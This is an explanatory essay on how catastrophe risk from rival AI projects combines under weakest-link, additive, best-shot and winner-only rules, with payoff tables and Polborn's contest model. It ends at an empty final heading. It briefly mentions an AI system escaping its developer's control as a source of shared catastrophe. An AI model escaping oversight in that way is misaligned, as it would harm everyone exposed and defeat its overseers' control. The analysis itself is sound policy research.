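# Weakest-link, best-shot and additive risk: how catastrophe risk combines across rival AI projects

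## Restraint as a shared good and the three classic rules

Several companies and states are trying to build the most capable artificial intelligence they can. These rival *projects* compete for customers, for military advantage, or simply to finish first. A *catastrophe* here is a disaster caused by AI that harms all the rivals, including those with no part in causing it. A project can race, which means developing at full speed with little precaution, or it can exercise *restraint*, which here means continuing to build but accepting slower progress or less capable AI to lower the chance of catastrophe.

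How much one project's restraint lowers the danger depends on how the projects' risks combine. The most reckless project may set the danger for everyone, so that care by the others makes no difference. Each project may instead add its own share, so that every careful project helps a little. Or one careful project may be able to protect the rest. A *combination rule* turns the choices of all the projects into one global probability of catastrophe. The three main candidates come from economics, where they began as a theory of dikes, walls and other shared defenses.

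### Who gains from restraint and who pays

An AI system that escapes its developer's control, or that a thief uses as a weapon, can do damage far from the laboratory that made it. Rival companies are exposed to that damage even if they have spent years on safety. AI scientists who met in Venice warned, in a statement printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

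This makes restraint a public good, which economists define by two properties. One person's enjoyment of the good leaves just as much for others, as with music but not rice, and nobody can keep others from enjoying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, which uses these examples, illustrates the second property with a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, his neighbour Sally can walk home in its light too. A lower chance of catastrophe has both properties. When one project exercises restraint, its rivals benefit from the added safety as much as it does, and it cannot charge them for it.

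In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out that a company bears the cost of its safety measures directly but cannot capture their full benefit. Companies and states may therefore free ride, spending too little on safety and relying on others to be cautious. If enough of them do, total spending on safety falls below the level that would be best for them all.

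A model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests how little one laboratory might achieve by slowing down alone. In its baseline race, the laboratories put half of their resources into research, and the risk to the industry is 75%. One laboratory then cuts its research share to 0.06%, the level that all of them would adopt under a coordinated plan. Its rivals respond by cutting theirs only to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule at the same 0.06% share would bring. These percentages are model outputs and not a forecast, but the theory of public goods also predicts a gap between acting alone and acting together.

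Restraint also has some benefits for the developer that exercises it, because customers like reliable systems and courts can make a careless developer pay for harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliability among the things that can stop competition from eroding safety. If these incentives are strong enough, a developer will be careful whatever its rivals do.

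### Hirshleifer's lowest dike

Economists had usually assumed that the total amount of a public good was the sum of what individuals contributed. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that it need not be. He imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, whose inhabitants each build a dike against the rising sea. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so the lowest dike determines everyone's protection, however high the others are.

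Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n people, and X for the amount of the good that all of them enjoy. Hirshleifer compared three formulas:

- Additive rule: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link rule: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot rule: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three rules with a city under attack. The additive rule applies if the strength of the city's one wall depends on the builders' total work. The weakest-link rule applies if each builder raises a separate stretch and the enemy climbs over the lowest point. The best-shot rule applies if the builders put up several walls and only the highest matters. If three builders contribute 3, 2 and 1 units of work, the same labour gives the city 6 units of protection under the additive rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 3 under the best-shot rule. Many real systems mix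 these cases. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to the original article, gives a weighted formula for rules between the sum and the minimum.

For AI, the contribution xᵢ is the care that project i takes, and X is everyone's protection against catastrophe. Under the additive rule, each project's care adds to X. Under the weakest-link rule, the least careful project alone determines X. Under the best-shot rule, the safest capable project determines X, because it can defend everyone against the others. The project must be capable as well as safe, since one that builds nothing has no means of defending anyone.

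The formulas measure protection, but people who discuss AI usually measure danger, so it is easy to get the sign wrong. Let a project's care, xᵢ, run from 0 to 1, and let its danger be the care it fails to take, dᵢ = 1 − xᵢ. Then min(xᵢ) = 1 − max(dᵢ), so the "weakest link" in AI safety is the most dangerous project, which may have the best engineers and the most computing power. Under the best-shot rule, the project with the highest level of care, and therefore the lowest level of danger, determines the overall protection.

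### How much people provide when nobody compels them

Hirshleifer asked how far voluntary contributions fall short of the best amount, which is the amount that maximizes the total benefit to everyone minus the total cost. Economists predict what people will do voluntarily by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the additive rule, and larger under the best-shot rule.

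The weakest-link half of this result holds because the rule takes away the reward for free riding, even though it lets one person ruin everything. Under the additive rule, an islander who skimps still benefits from what the neighbours add, but on Anarchia an islander who builds low gets little protection, whatever the neighbours do. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

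In Varian's model, each player receives v·P(X) − c·x, where P(X) is the chance that the system holds at protection level X, v is the value to the player of the system holding, x is the player's effort, and c is the cost of one unit of effort. More protection always raises P, but each further unit raises it by less. P′(X) is the gain in P from one more unit. With n identical players and v = c = 1, a player under the additive rule stops when one more unit is worth only what it costs that player, at P′(X) = 1. But all n players benefit from that unit, so the group would do best to continue until n·P′(X) = 1. As n grows, the best amount rises while the voluntary amount stays the same. Under the weakest-link rule, raising protection by one unit takes an extra unit from every player. The group's costs then rise n-fold along with its benefits, so its condition is n·P′(X) = n. This reduces to P′(X)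 = 1, which is also where each player would stop alone.

This coincidence requires identical players. If one islander fears the sea less than the others, or pays more for stone, that islander's preferred height becomes the height for all, because nobody gains by building above the lowest dike. Some shortfall then returns, and it tends to worsen as the group grows. Varian shows that when costs differ, the player with the highest cost sets the level under the weakest-link rule, and each newcomer may have the highest cost yet.

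The players also have to reach the right equilibrium, and under the weakest-link rule there are many. Brooks reproduces a textbook version with two players, in which contributing costs 1 and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. Each player gains 1 if both contribute and 0 if neither does, while a lone contributor loses 1. Both contributing is an equilibrium, but so is neither contributing, since nobody wants to be the only contributor. Varian finds that only the best equilibrium remains when the players move in turn and the second can see what the first has done, because the first player then knows that the second will match its effort up to a limit.

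Under the best-shot rule, one contribution is enough, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to make it. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth, where a single successful interception protects the whole planet. A rich country may still pay for the spacecraft alone because it has so much to lose. Blomquist and colleagues see a similar possibility in AI, where a great power might set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and protect others in the process. They add that such unilateral decisions can also speed up the race. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports Hirshleifer's later tests of all three rules in laboratory games.

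Brooks objects to the island story itself, because a nervous islander could build a dike around all of his own land, including the side that faces his neighbour. If two people each own half of a square island, one of them can build three lengths of dike instead of two and stay dry whatever the other does. The second can then protect his own half with two more lengths, which makes five in total, when four around the coast would have been enough. On this view cooperation still saves money, but the careless neighbour no longer decides everyone's fate. Whether the objection applies to AI depends on whether a state or company could protect itself from a rival's failure. It perhaps could if the accident were limited, but it could not if the catastrophe harmed all the rivals, and in that case the lowest dike would still be as important as in the original story.

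### Four games between two rivals

Hirshleifer's formulas leave out a difference between islanders and AI developers. An islander who builds a high dike loses stone and labour but does not lose the island to the neighbour, whereas a developer who slows down may lose the lead. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. Such a call is hard to act on because, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) puts it, each firm may reason that a rival will press ahead if it slows. It also notes that rivals can end up restraining one another if they share an interest in avoiding a disaster. The outcome depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, and game theory sorts the possibilities by the order of the payoffs.

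Take two projects, each of which chooses restraint or racing. Four letters, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) uses for games of this kind, stand for what a project receives:

- R (reward): both projects restrain.
- T (temptation): it races while the other restrains.
- S (sucker's payoff): it restrains while the other races.
- P (punishment): both projects race.

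A choice is *dominant* if it leaves a player better off than the alternative whatever the other player does. Comparing R with T shows a project's best reply to a careful rival, and comparing S with P shows its best reply to a racing one. The project has a dominant choice if both replies are the same.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
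| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R above T and P, which are above S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

(Stag hunt and chicken each have a further equilibrium, in which the players choose at random.)

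In the **prisoner's dilemma**, racing is the dominant strategy, but both players end up worse off than if both had held back. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a local radio station at 100, and setting it up costs 150. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50, while Sally listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by refusing to pay, whatever the other does, so the station never opens and both get nothing.

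The **stag hunt** has no dominant choice, and each player does best by doing what the other does. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* gives the example of group work that succeeds only if everyone pitches in. Each member wants to work if the rest do, but has no reason to continue once anyone quits. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In the encyclopedia's version, a share of the stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter whose partner deserts gets 0. A hunter who sees a 50% chance of desertion has an expected payoff of 2 from the stag and a certain 3 from the hare, and so chooses the hare. Mistrust alone can spoil the hunt, even though neither hunter would gain by betraying the other.

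In **chicken**, each player's best reply is to do the opposite of the other. Two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who is sure the other will swerve keeps going, and one who is sure the other will keep going swerves, because a crash is worse than losing face. Each driver therefore has a reason to look stubborn so that the other swerves, but if both hold out too long, they crash.

**Harmony** is the easy case because restraint is dominant. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Interdependent Decisions* describes two neighbours who cannot stand each other and are putting up a fence between their yards when a favourite television programme comes on. Each would rather finish the fence together than leave the work to the other, and would rather finish it alone than see it left undone. So both keep working, and they need no trust, goodwill or enforcement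 to do so.

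## How the rule for combining risk decides which game is played

Two AI projects play one of these four games, depending on what each can win by racing and how much danger its racing adds. The rule for combining risk determines the added danger, so changing the rule can change the game even if the prize and the fear of disaster stay the same. Economists have seen this in pollution and other problems that cross borders. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) notes that these problems are sometimes prisoner's dilemmas, but are often games of chicken or coordination games such as the stag hunt. The game depends on how individual actions determine the overall level of the good.

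### Two projects and two tests

Two equal projects, A and B, each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or to show restraint, which means building carefully rather than stopping. P₀ is the global probability of catastrophe if neither project races, P₁ if exactly one races, and P₂ if both do. Each project loses 100 in a catastrophe. A project that races alone gains 6 and its rival loses 6. If both race, neither gets ahead, so neither gains. The units are arbitrary, and only the size of the gain from racing alone relative to the loss from catastrophe matters.

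A project's payoff is the prize it wins or loses, minus 100 times the risk:

- Both restrain: each receives −100P₀.
- One races: the racer receives 6 − 100P₁, and the other receives −6 − 100P₁.
- Both race: each receives −100P₂.

Suppose B restrains. A does better to restrain too if −100P₀ is greater than 6 − 100P₁, which rearranges to:

100 × (P₁ − P₀) > 6

Now suppose B races. A does better to restrain if −6 − 100P₁ is greater than −100P₂, which rearranges to:

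100 × (P₂ − P₁) > 6

Either way, restraint is in a project's own interest when the risk it removes, multiplied by 100, exceeds 6. The *marginal risk* of a project's choice is the change in global risk that the choice causes, given what the other project does. Neither test depends on the total level of risk. A project could face a 60% chance of catastrophe and still have no selfish reason to be careful, if the chance would be 60% whatever it did.

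The 6 on the right-hand side is a gain forgone in the first test and a loss suffered in the second. It cancels out of the two projects' combined payoff, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The combined payoff is therefore −200 times the risk, so the pair always does best by making the risk as low as possible. Any racing happens because each project is trying to win the prize for itself.

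*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar pair of tests to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It derives one threshold for pausing when the rival pauses and another for when the rival races. In the main scenarios, a state must fear the catastrophe more to pause when its rival races than when its rival pauses.

To put numbers into the tests, suppose that careful building carries no risk (P₀ = 0) and that a racing project has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing prevents it. In addition to Hirshleifer's three rules, there is now a fourth, the *winner-only rule*, under which only the safety of the first project to finish matters.

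| Rule | P₁ | P₂ | Value of restraint if the rival restrains | Value of restraint if the rival races | Game when the prize is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 10% | 10% | 10 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| Additive | 10% | 19% | 10 | 9 | Harmony |
| Best-shot | 0% | 10% | 0 | 10 | Chicken |
| Winner-only | 5% | 10% | 5 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A project does better with restraint wherever restraint's value in the table is above 6. Under every rule except the additive one, the two values add up to 10, and these rules differ only in how they divide that total between the two situations.

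### Weakest-link risk: a stag hunt

Under the weakest-link rule, the risk is 10% whether one project races or both do. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −16, −4 |
| **A races** | −4, −16 | −10, −10 |

If B restrains, A also restrains, because it gets 0 by restraining and −4 by racing. If B races, A also races, because it gets −10 by racing and −16 by restraining. In that case, the danger would stay at 10% even if A restrained, and A would lose another 6.

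As with the two hunters, mistrust alone can lead both projects to race. Let t be the probability that B races. A's expected payoff is −16t from restraint and −4(1 − t) − 10t from racing, so restraint is better only if t is below 40%.

A second, equally reckless project adds no danger only if both projects would fail in the same circumstances. If they made separate mistakes, two would be more dangerous than one. Conitzer (2026) describes a case of shared failure in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system builds a better one, which in turn builds a better one. Perhaps every process of this kind ends in disaster, or perhaps none does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger to that of the first.

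Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a single candle will burn the whole place down. A tenant living there alone would not light one. But a tenant whose neighbour is already burning candles gains no safety by abstaining, and may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that both tenants would end up burning candles, since not lighting them is the natural default, and suggests that they might have drifted into this equilibrium. They might have burned tiny candles for years without harm, so that when only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them.

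The zero in the weakest-link row means that making the disaster larger does not deter a project whose rival is racing. The project's own choice adds no risk, so it adds no expected loss, whether the disaster is sized at 100 or a million. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar result by modelling a race in which each side must decide when to deploy a powerful AI. If the catastrophe is just as likely whatever a project does, the loss counts equally against every option and cancels out. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that even an enormous shared loss will not deter the rivals.

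But Tan makes that argument only for a race already under way, where the rival is assumed to be racing. Before a race starts, a larger loss does encourage restraint. If the loss is 200 instead of 100, a project restrains unless it thinks its rival is more than 70% likely to race. With a loss of 1,000, that threshold rises to 94%. So under the weakest-link rule, the size of the disaster stops mattering only when a project is nearly certain that its rival will race.

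### Additive risk: harmony

If each racing project makes mistakes independently of the other, the probability that both avoid catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the risk when both race is 19%. The risk would be higher with more than two racing projects.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −16, −4 |
| **A races** | −4, −16 | −19, −19 |

Only the bottom right cell has changed, but that turns the stag hunt into harmony. If the rival races, restraint now cuts the danger from 19% to 10%. The careful project gains 9 from this and gives up 6, so it restrains itself even if it doesn't trust its rival. The gain is 9 rather than 10 because in 1% of cases both projects would have failed, so restraint by one would not have prevented the catastrophe.

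Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, found the same two numbers in a problem about airline baggage. Each of two airlines can pay c to screen the bags its own passengers check in. An airline that does not screen has a probability p of taking a bomb on board in those bags. If one airline does not screen, a bomb passes from it to the other with probability q. An explosion costs L, and two explosions are no worse than one. Screening pays if c is below pL when the other airline screens, and if c is below pL(1 − q) when it does not. If p and q are 10% and L is 100, the limits are 10 and 9.

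Independent risks can produce a stag hunt instead of harmony. In Kunreuther and Heal's example, the limits are 100 and 80 and screening costs 95, so each airline screens only if the other does. The two AI projects would be in the same position if the prize lay between 9 and 10.

Most real cases probably fall between independent and identical mistakes, as Conitzer also thinks. In the example, with P₁ at 10% and a prize of 6, the game changes when P₂ is 16%. Above that, restraint is the better response to a racing rival. P₂ stays above 16% as long as the chance that one racing project would fail, given that the other would, is below 40%. That chance is 10% for independent mistakes and 100% for identical ones. So each project still has its own reason to be careful even if the two share a fair number of flaws.

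In *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, Holzinger gives the prisoner's dilemma as the usual game under the additive rule, the stag hunt when everyone must contribute, and chicken when one contributor is enough. Holzinger also notes that the additive game is harmony if a contributor gains more from its own contribution than it gives up. This applies to a project that gives up 6 to avoid an expected loss of 9 or 10.

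### Best-shot risk: chicken

Under the best-shot rule, a careful project that keeps building can protect everyone, perhaps by stopping a rival's dangerous system before it does harm. One careful project brings the risk to zero, so the risk is 10% only if both projects race.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −6 | −10, −10 |

Under the best-shot rule, a project with a careful rival can race without adding risk, because the rival's precautions protect both. If the rival races, the project should restrain itself, because doing so removes the whole 10% risk, which is worth 10, and gives up 6. Restraint therefore helps more against a determined racer under this rule than under any other. The arrangement is unfair, though, because the careful project loses 6 to the rival it is protecting.

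As with the two drivers, a project gains by looking stubborn. If A can convince B that it will race whatever happens, B restrains itself and A gets the payoff of 6. If neither can commit itself and both choose at random, each races with a probability of 60% in equilibrium. Both then race 36% of the time, each leaving protection to the other, and these cases account for the entire 3.6% risk of catastrophe.

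### Winner-only risk: a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose finally that the outcome depends only on the first project to finish. If its AI is safe, the danger is over, and if not, nothing the other project has done can help. Suppose also that a careful project beats a racing one half the time. When one project races, the risk is half of 10%, or 5%. When both race, a racer is certain to win, so the risk is 10%.

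| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −11, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −11 | −10, −10 |

Racing is now the better choice in both columns, though by a margin of only 1. Both projects therefore race and end up with −10, when both could have had 0. Restraint still lowers the danger from 10% to 5% when the rival races. That reduction is worth 5 to the project that restrains, but the project gives up 6 by not racing. The rival also gains 5 from the lower danger, but the project that restrains has no reason to count that gain.

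This result depends heavily on both projects being equally likely to finish first. Let w be the probability that a racing project beats a careful one. P₁ is then w times 10%, and the two values of restraint are 10w and 10(1 − w). With a prize of 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if w is between 40% and 60%. If care slows a project so much that the racer wins more than 60% of the time, the game becomes a stag hunt, and at w = 1 it is the weakest-link case. If the racer wins less than 40% of the time, perhaps because it started far behind, the game is chicken, and at w = 0 it is the best-shot case. In published winner-only models, including that of Roussel and colleagues, these odds depend on each project's capability and care.

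### When the prize doubles

If the prize rises from 6 to 12 and all the risks stay the same, restraint is worthwhile only if it removes an expected loss of more than 12. The most it removes under any of the rules is 10.

| Rule | Both restrain: each gets | One races: the racer gets | One races: the other gets | Both race: each gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 0 | 2 | −22 | −10 |
| Additive | 0 | 2 | −22 | −19 |
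| Best-shot | 0 | 12 | −12 | −10 |
| Winner-only | 0 | 7 | −17 | −10 |

All four games are now prisoner's dilemmas. Each becomes one when the prize passes 10, the expected loss from a single racer, except the winner-only game, which becomes one when the prize passes 5 and is harmony below that. The weakest-link game remains a stag hunt and the best-shot game remains chicken however small the prize, although a project gives up almost nothing by restraining when the prize is near zero. The combination rule therefore decides which game is played only when the prize is large enough to tempt a project but smaller than the expected loss that its racing can cause.

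With the larger prize, the rule still affects how much danger the race creates. Two racing projects create a 19% risk under the additive rule and a 10% risk under the others. If one project restrained itself while its rival raced, the risk would still fall under every rule except the weakest-link, but restraint would no longer be in that project's own interest.

The switch also works in reverse. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (2024) describes a prisoner's dilemma that becomes chicken once the benefits of cooperation are large enough. A player then does better by cooperating if the other defects, but not if the other cooperates. The best-shot game changes in the same way when the prize falls from 12 to 6.

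There is some reason to think the prize matters a great deal in AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates two reasons why laboratories race: they compete for commercial leadership, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's baseline model, full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If the risk is 25%, the share falls to 69%. These shares depend on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the baseline and 44% at the lower risk. Even the lowest of these model results gives the prize a large part in the race. Tan proposes reducing the prize directly by having the winner share the proceeds.

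### Where the example is too simple

The two projects in this example are equal, unlike real rivals. Suppose instead that A gives up 12 by restraining itself and B gives up only 6, perhaps because A has more to win. A then races under every rule. Under the weakest-link rule, B expects this and races too, although it would have preferred restraint if A had also restrained itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses games of this type, in which only one player has a dominant choice and the other, knowing this, responds in a way that leads to an outcome both dislike. Under the additive rule, B restrains itself anyway and the risk stays at 10%. Kunreuther and Heal likewise find that one airline may screen its bags while the other does not, if their costs differ enough. Under the best-shot rule, B's restraint removes the danger altogether. Under the winner-only rule, both race.

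Inequality can also come from a head start. Roussel and colleagues compare a frontrunner with a laggard and find conditions under which the frontrunner pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

In the two-project example, the prize is fixed, and one side wins only what the other loses. In Conitzer's matrices, each side that starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, even if the other side starts too. If each process causes expected damage of ¾ to both sides, and the damages add up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the expected damage is 3/2, each side does best not to start, whatever the other does. If it is ¼, both sides start and each comes out ahead by ½, so mutual restraint would leave them worse off. Mutual restraint cannot leave both sides worse off in the two-project example, because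 racing together wins nothing and adds risk. If advanced AI brought large benefits to everyone who built it, the example would overstate the case for restraint.

In these games, the loss from a catastrophe is subtracted from the payoff, so a lone racer keeps its prize of 6 even after a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues instead award the prize only if there is no catastrophe. At a 10% risk, that rule would reduce a prize of 6 to an expected 5.4 and a prize of 12 to 10.8, and none of the eight games would change. The rule would matter more at a much higher risk, such as 75%, where a prize of 12 would fall to an expected 3.

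Both projects also agree on the probabilities, which may be the least realistic assumption. A project that puts the danger of racing at 5%, when its rival puts it at 10%, sees only about half as much value in restraint. With a prize of 6, it will race under all four rules, just as if the prize had doubled. Its rival may believe that the two are in a stag hunt and try to build trust, but the more optimistic project will see no reason to hold back whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the danger they perceive. They cite expert statements, polls and government policy to argue that the perceived danger has been rising since 2023.

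Finally, the two projects choose only once. Holzinger notes that repeated play allows many more equilibria, because a player can base its choice on what the other did last time.

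## One reckless project is enough, and recklessness helps to win

In the weakest-link example, two projects that trusted each other could both build carefully, but only because each faced an all-or-nothing choice. Real developers can loosen their precautions a little at a time, and each step may make the product slightly stronger while slightly increasing the danger.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, combines the weakest-link rule with a contest that the least restrained player is most likely to win. Restraint here means putting tighter limits on a technology that everyone keeps building. He finds that the players may take very large risks even if they all fear catastrophe much more than they want to win.

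### An unknown threshold and a contest

Polborn begins with the atomic bomb, which some Manhattan Project physicists worried might start a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought that even Nazi rule would be better than taking that chance. The work went on after a calculation put the risk slightly below his limit of three in a million. Polborn calls such precision fantasy. In any one physical model the explosion either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't, so the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right model. Bomb designers sometimes had the wrong one. An early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy they had calculated, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium would stay nearly inert.

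The model represents this uncertainty as an unknown threshold. Each of n players develops a version of the same technology and chooses a number x, which measures how loose the limits on it are. For AI, x measures how much the system may do on its own. If any player's x reaches the threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. F(x) is the probability that a given x reaches the threshold.

All the players face the same threshold, so if the loosest player is safe, the stricter ones are safe too. If m is the loosest level anyone has chosen, the global risk is therefore F(m), however strict the others are. As in Conitzer's flammable house, a second reckless player adds no danger.

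If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and player i wins with probability

wᵢ = xᵢᵏ ÷ (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + xₙᵏ)

The exponent k measures how decisive the contest is. Everyone has nearly the same chance of winning when k is close to zero, but the player with the loosest limits is almost sure to win when k is very large. If one of two rivals has limits 10% looser than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when k is 3 and 95% when k is 30. The same formula can describe shares of a market instead of chances of winning all of it.

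A catastrophe costs each player 1, losing the contest safely is worth 0, and winning is worth vᵢ. Player i's expected payoff is therefore

Uᵢ = (1 − F(m)) × wᵢ × vᵢ − F(m)

A player with a v of 0.1 would accept up to 1 percentage point of added catastrophe risk to raise its chance of winning by 10 points. Compton's first reaction corresponds to a v of zero.

### Why all the players choose the same level

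Take two rivals, A and B, with v = 0.1 and k = 3, and suppose risk rises in proportion to looseness, so a level of 10 carries a 10% risk. If B has chosen 10 and A has chosen 8, the global risk is 10% because B is looser. If there is no catastrophe, A wins 34% of the time, or half the time if it loosens its limits to 10. Loosening them leaves the global risk at 10%, so A's payoff improves from −0.070 to −0.055.

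A's stricter limits were making nobody safer. The same is true of any player stricter than its loosest rival, so every such player gains by loosening its limits to match that rival's, provided it places some value on winning. This is why, in any equilibrium where the players do not choose at random, their limits are all equally strict.

If A went beyond 10, it would raise the global risk. At 11 it would win 57% of the time, but the risk would be 11% and its payoff would fall to −0.059. So A stops at 10, and since B has no reason to move either, both players at 10 is an equilibrium. If both were at 5, each would get −0.0025, but either could get −0.0010 by loosening to 5.5, so that is not an equilibrium. No equilibrium in the model is completely safe, because when the risk is very low, a small loosening adds hardly any danger but still improves the chance of winning.

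The players may value victory differently. A given loosening adds the same danger and the same chance of winning whoever does it, but the added chance is worth more to a player with a higher v, so the player that values victory most is the first to be tempted to loosen further. If a common level is loose enough that this player will not loosen further, nobody else will either. If both rivals have a v of 0.01, the lowest risk at which they can settle is 0.7%. If one of them has a v of 0.1 instead, that minimum rises to 6.7%, and the more cautious rival follows the eager one up to that level.

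It is also always an equilibrium for all players to drop all limits. Once one player has done so, the risk is at its maximum, and a rival that keeps its limits only makes its own defeat more likely. In the proportional example, every common level looser than the lowest stable one is also an equilibrium. If AI without limits carried a 50% risk, two rivals with v = 0.1 and k = 3 could settle at any risk between 6.7% and 50%.

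### How much risk remains in the best equilibrium

The lowest stable risk in the proportional example follows from comparing what a player gains and loses by going slightly further than the rest. When all n players are level, loosening by 1% raises a player's chance of winning by about k(n − 1)/n² percentage points, which is 0.75 points for two players with k = 3. It also raises the risk by 1% of its current value. A catastrophe costs the player 1 and also the prize it could otherwise expect, which is v/n. The player stops gaining when

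(1 − F) × v × k(n − 1)/n² = F × (1 + v/n)

Solving for F gives Polborn's formula for the risk:

F = 1 ÷ [1 + n²(1 + v/n) ÷ ((n − 1)kv)]

With two players, v = 0.1 and k = 3, the second term in the brackets is 4 × 1.05 ÷ 0.3 = 14, so the risk is 1/15, or 6.7%. With three players it is 6.1%. If k is 30, the risk for two players rises to 42%, although each still values victory at only a tenth of its loss from a catastrophe.

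The formula has no term for how dangerous the technology is. If every unit of looseness carried twice the risk, the players would choose limits twice as tight and end up with the same probability of catastrophe. That probability depends on the size of the prize and the decisiveness of the contest, almost entirely through their product. A prize of 0.01 in a contest with k = 300 gives a risk of about 43%, close to the result for a prize of 0.1 with k = 30.

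Even in the 6.7% equilibrium, each rival has an expected payoff of −0.02, which is worse than the 0 it would get from losing to a safe rival. Both would be better off if they kept the technology safe and left the winner to chance, but then either could gain by loosening its limits a little. A developer with no rivals would be sure of the prize, so it would choose the loosest limits that carried no risk.

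If a contest is decisive enough, rivals drop all their limits. Suppose that AI without any limits carried a 30% risk. With decisiveness k = 30, two rivals would want to keep loosening their limits until the risk reached 42%. Even with no limits the risk is lower than that, so both would drop them entirely. Polborn proves that for any prize, however small, some degree of decisiveness has this effect.

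Hirshleifer was more hopeful about the weakest-link rule because an islander who skimps on his dike is flooded along with everyone else. But in Polborn's model, the player who skimps is also the most likely to win.

### Why two rivals are worse than ten

A player that dies in a catastrophe loses just as much however many others die with it, whereas shared problems such as pollution usually get worse as more people take part, since each bears a smaller share of the harm. A small advantage also adds less to a player's chance of victory when there are more rivals. With k = 30, loosening by 1% adds about 7.5 percentage points against one rival, but only 2.7 against nine. Polborn therefore concludes that two players are the worst case. His formula gives a risk of 21% for ten players, half the figure for two.

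That 21% is too low, because the formula accounts only for players loosening their limits slightly. With ten players at a common risk of 21%, each has a 10% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. A player that loosens its limits by 10% raises that chance to 66%, while the global risk rises only to 23%. Its payoff improves from −0.20 to −0.18, so the players would not stay at 21%. Polborn's full equilibrium condition, which accounts for loosening by any amount, puts the lowest stable risk for ten players at about 34%.

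| Decisiveness (k) | Players | Risk by the formula | Lowest stable risk by the full condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 30 | 2 | 42% | 42% |
| 30 | 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 30 | 10 | 21% | 34% |

(The prize is worth 0.1 to every player.)

Two players are still the worst case in this example, but in a very decisive contest the extra rivals help less than the formula suggests.

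Adding competitors makes the outcome safer only if the newcomers are not much keener to win than the existing players. If a third player with a v of 0.2 joins two players with a v of 0.1 in a contest with k = 3, the lowest stable risk rises from 6.7% to 11%.

Polborn also assumes that nobody values victory at more than 1. A player who valued it at exactly 1 would be indifferent between a safe defeat and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe, and Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse the toss. The assumption is necessary because a player in a larger field expects less of the prize and so has less to lose from a catastrophe. If the prize were large enough, having less to lose could outweigh the smaller gain from recklessness. The shared threshold also matters, because if each player could fail in its own way, every newcomer would add danger.

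In the model, loosening limits has no downside except the danger. If stronger AI also required expensive investment, players with much less to gain might not match the leaders, and a decisive contest would no longer always end with everyone dropping their limits. Polborn expects his other main results to hold even with this change.

All these comparisons use the lowest-risk equilibrium. Even if that equilibrium is riskier with two players than with ten, two players may still do better in practice if they are more likely to reach theirs.

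### Which equilibrium people reach

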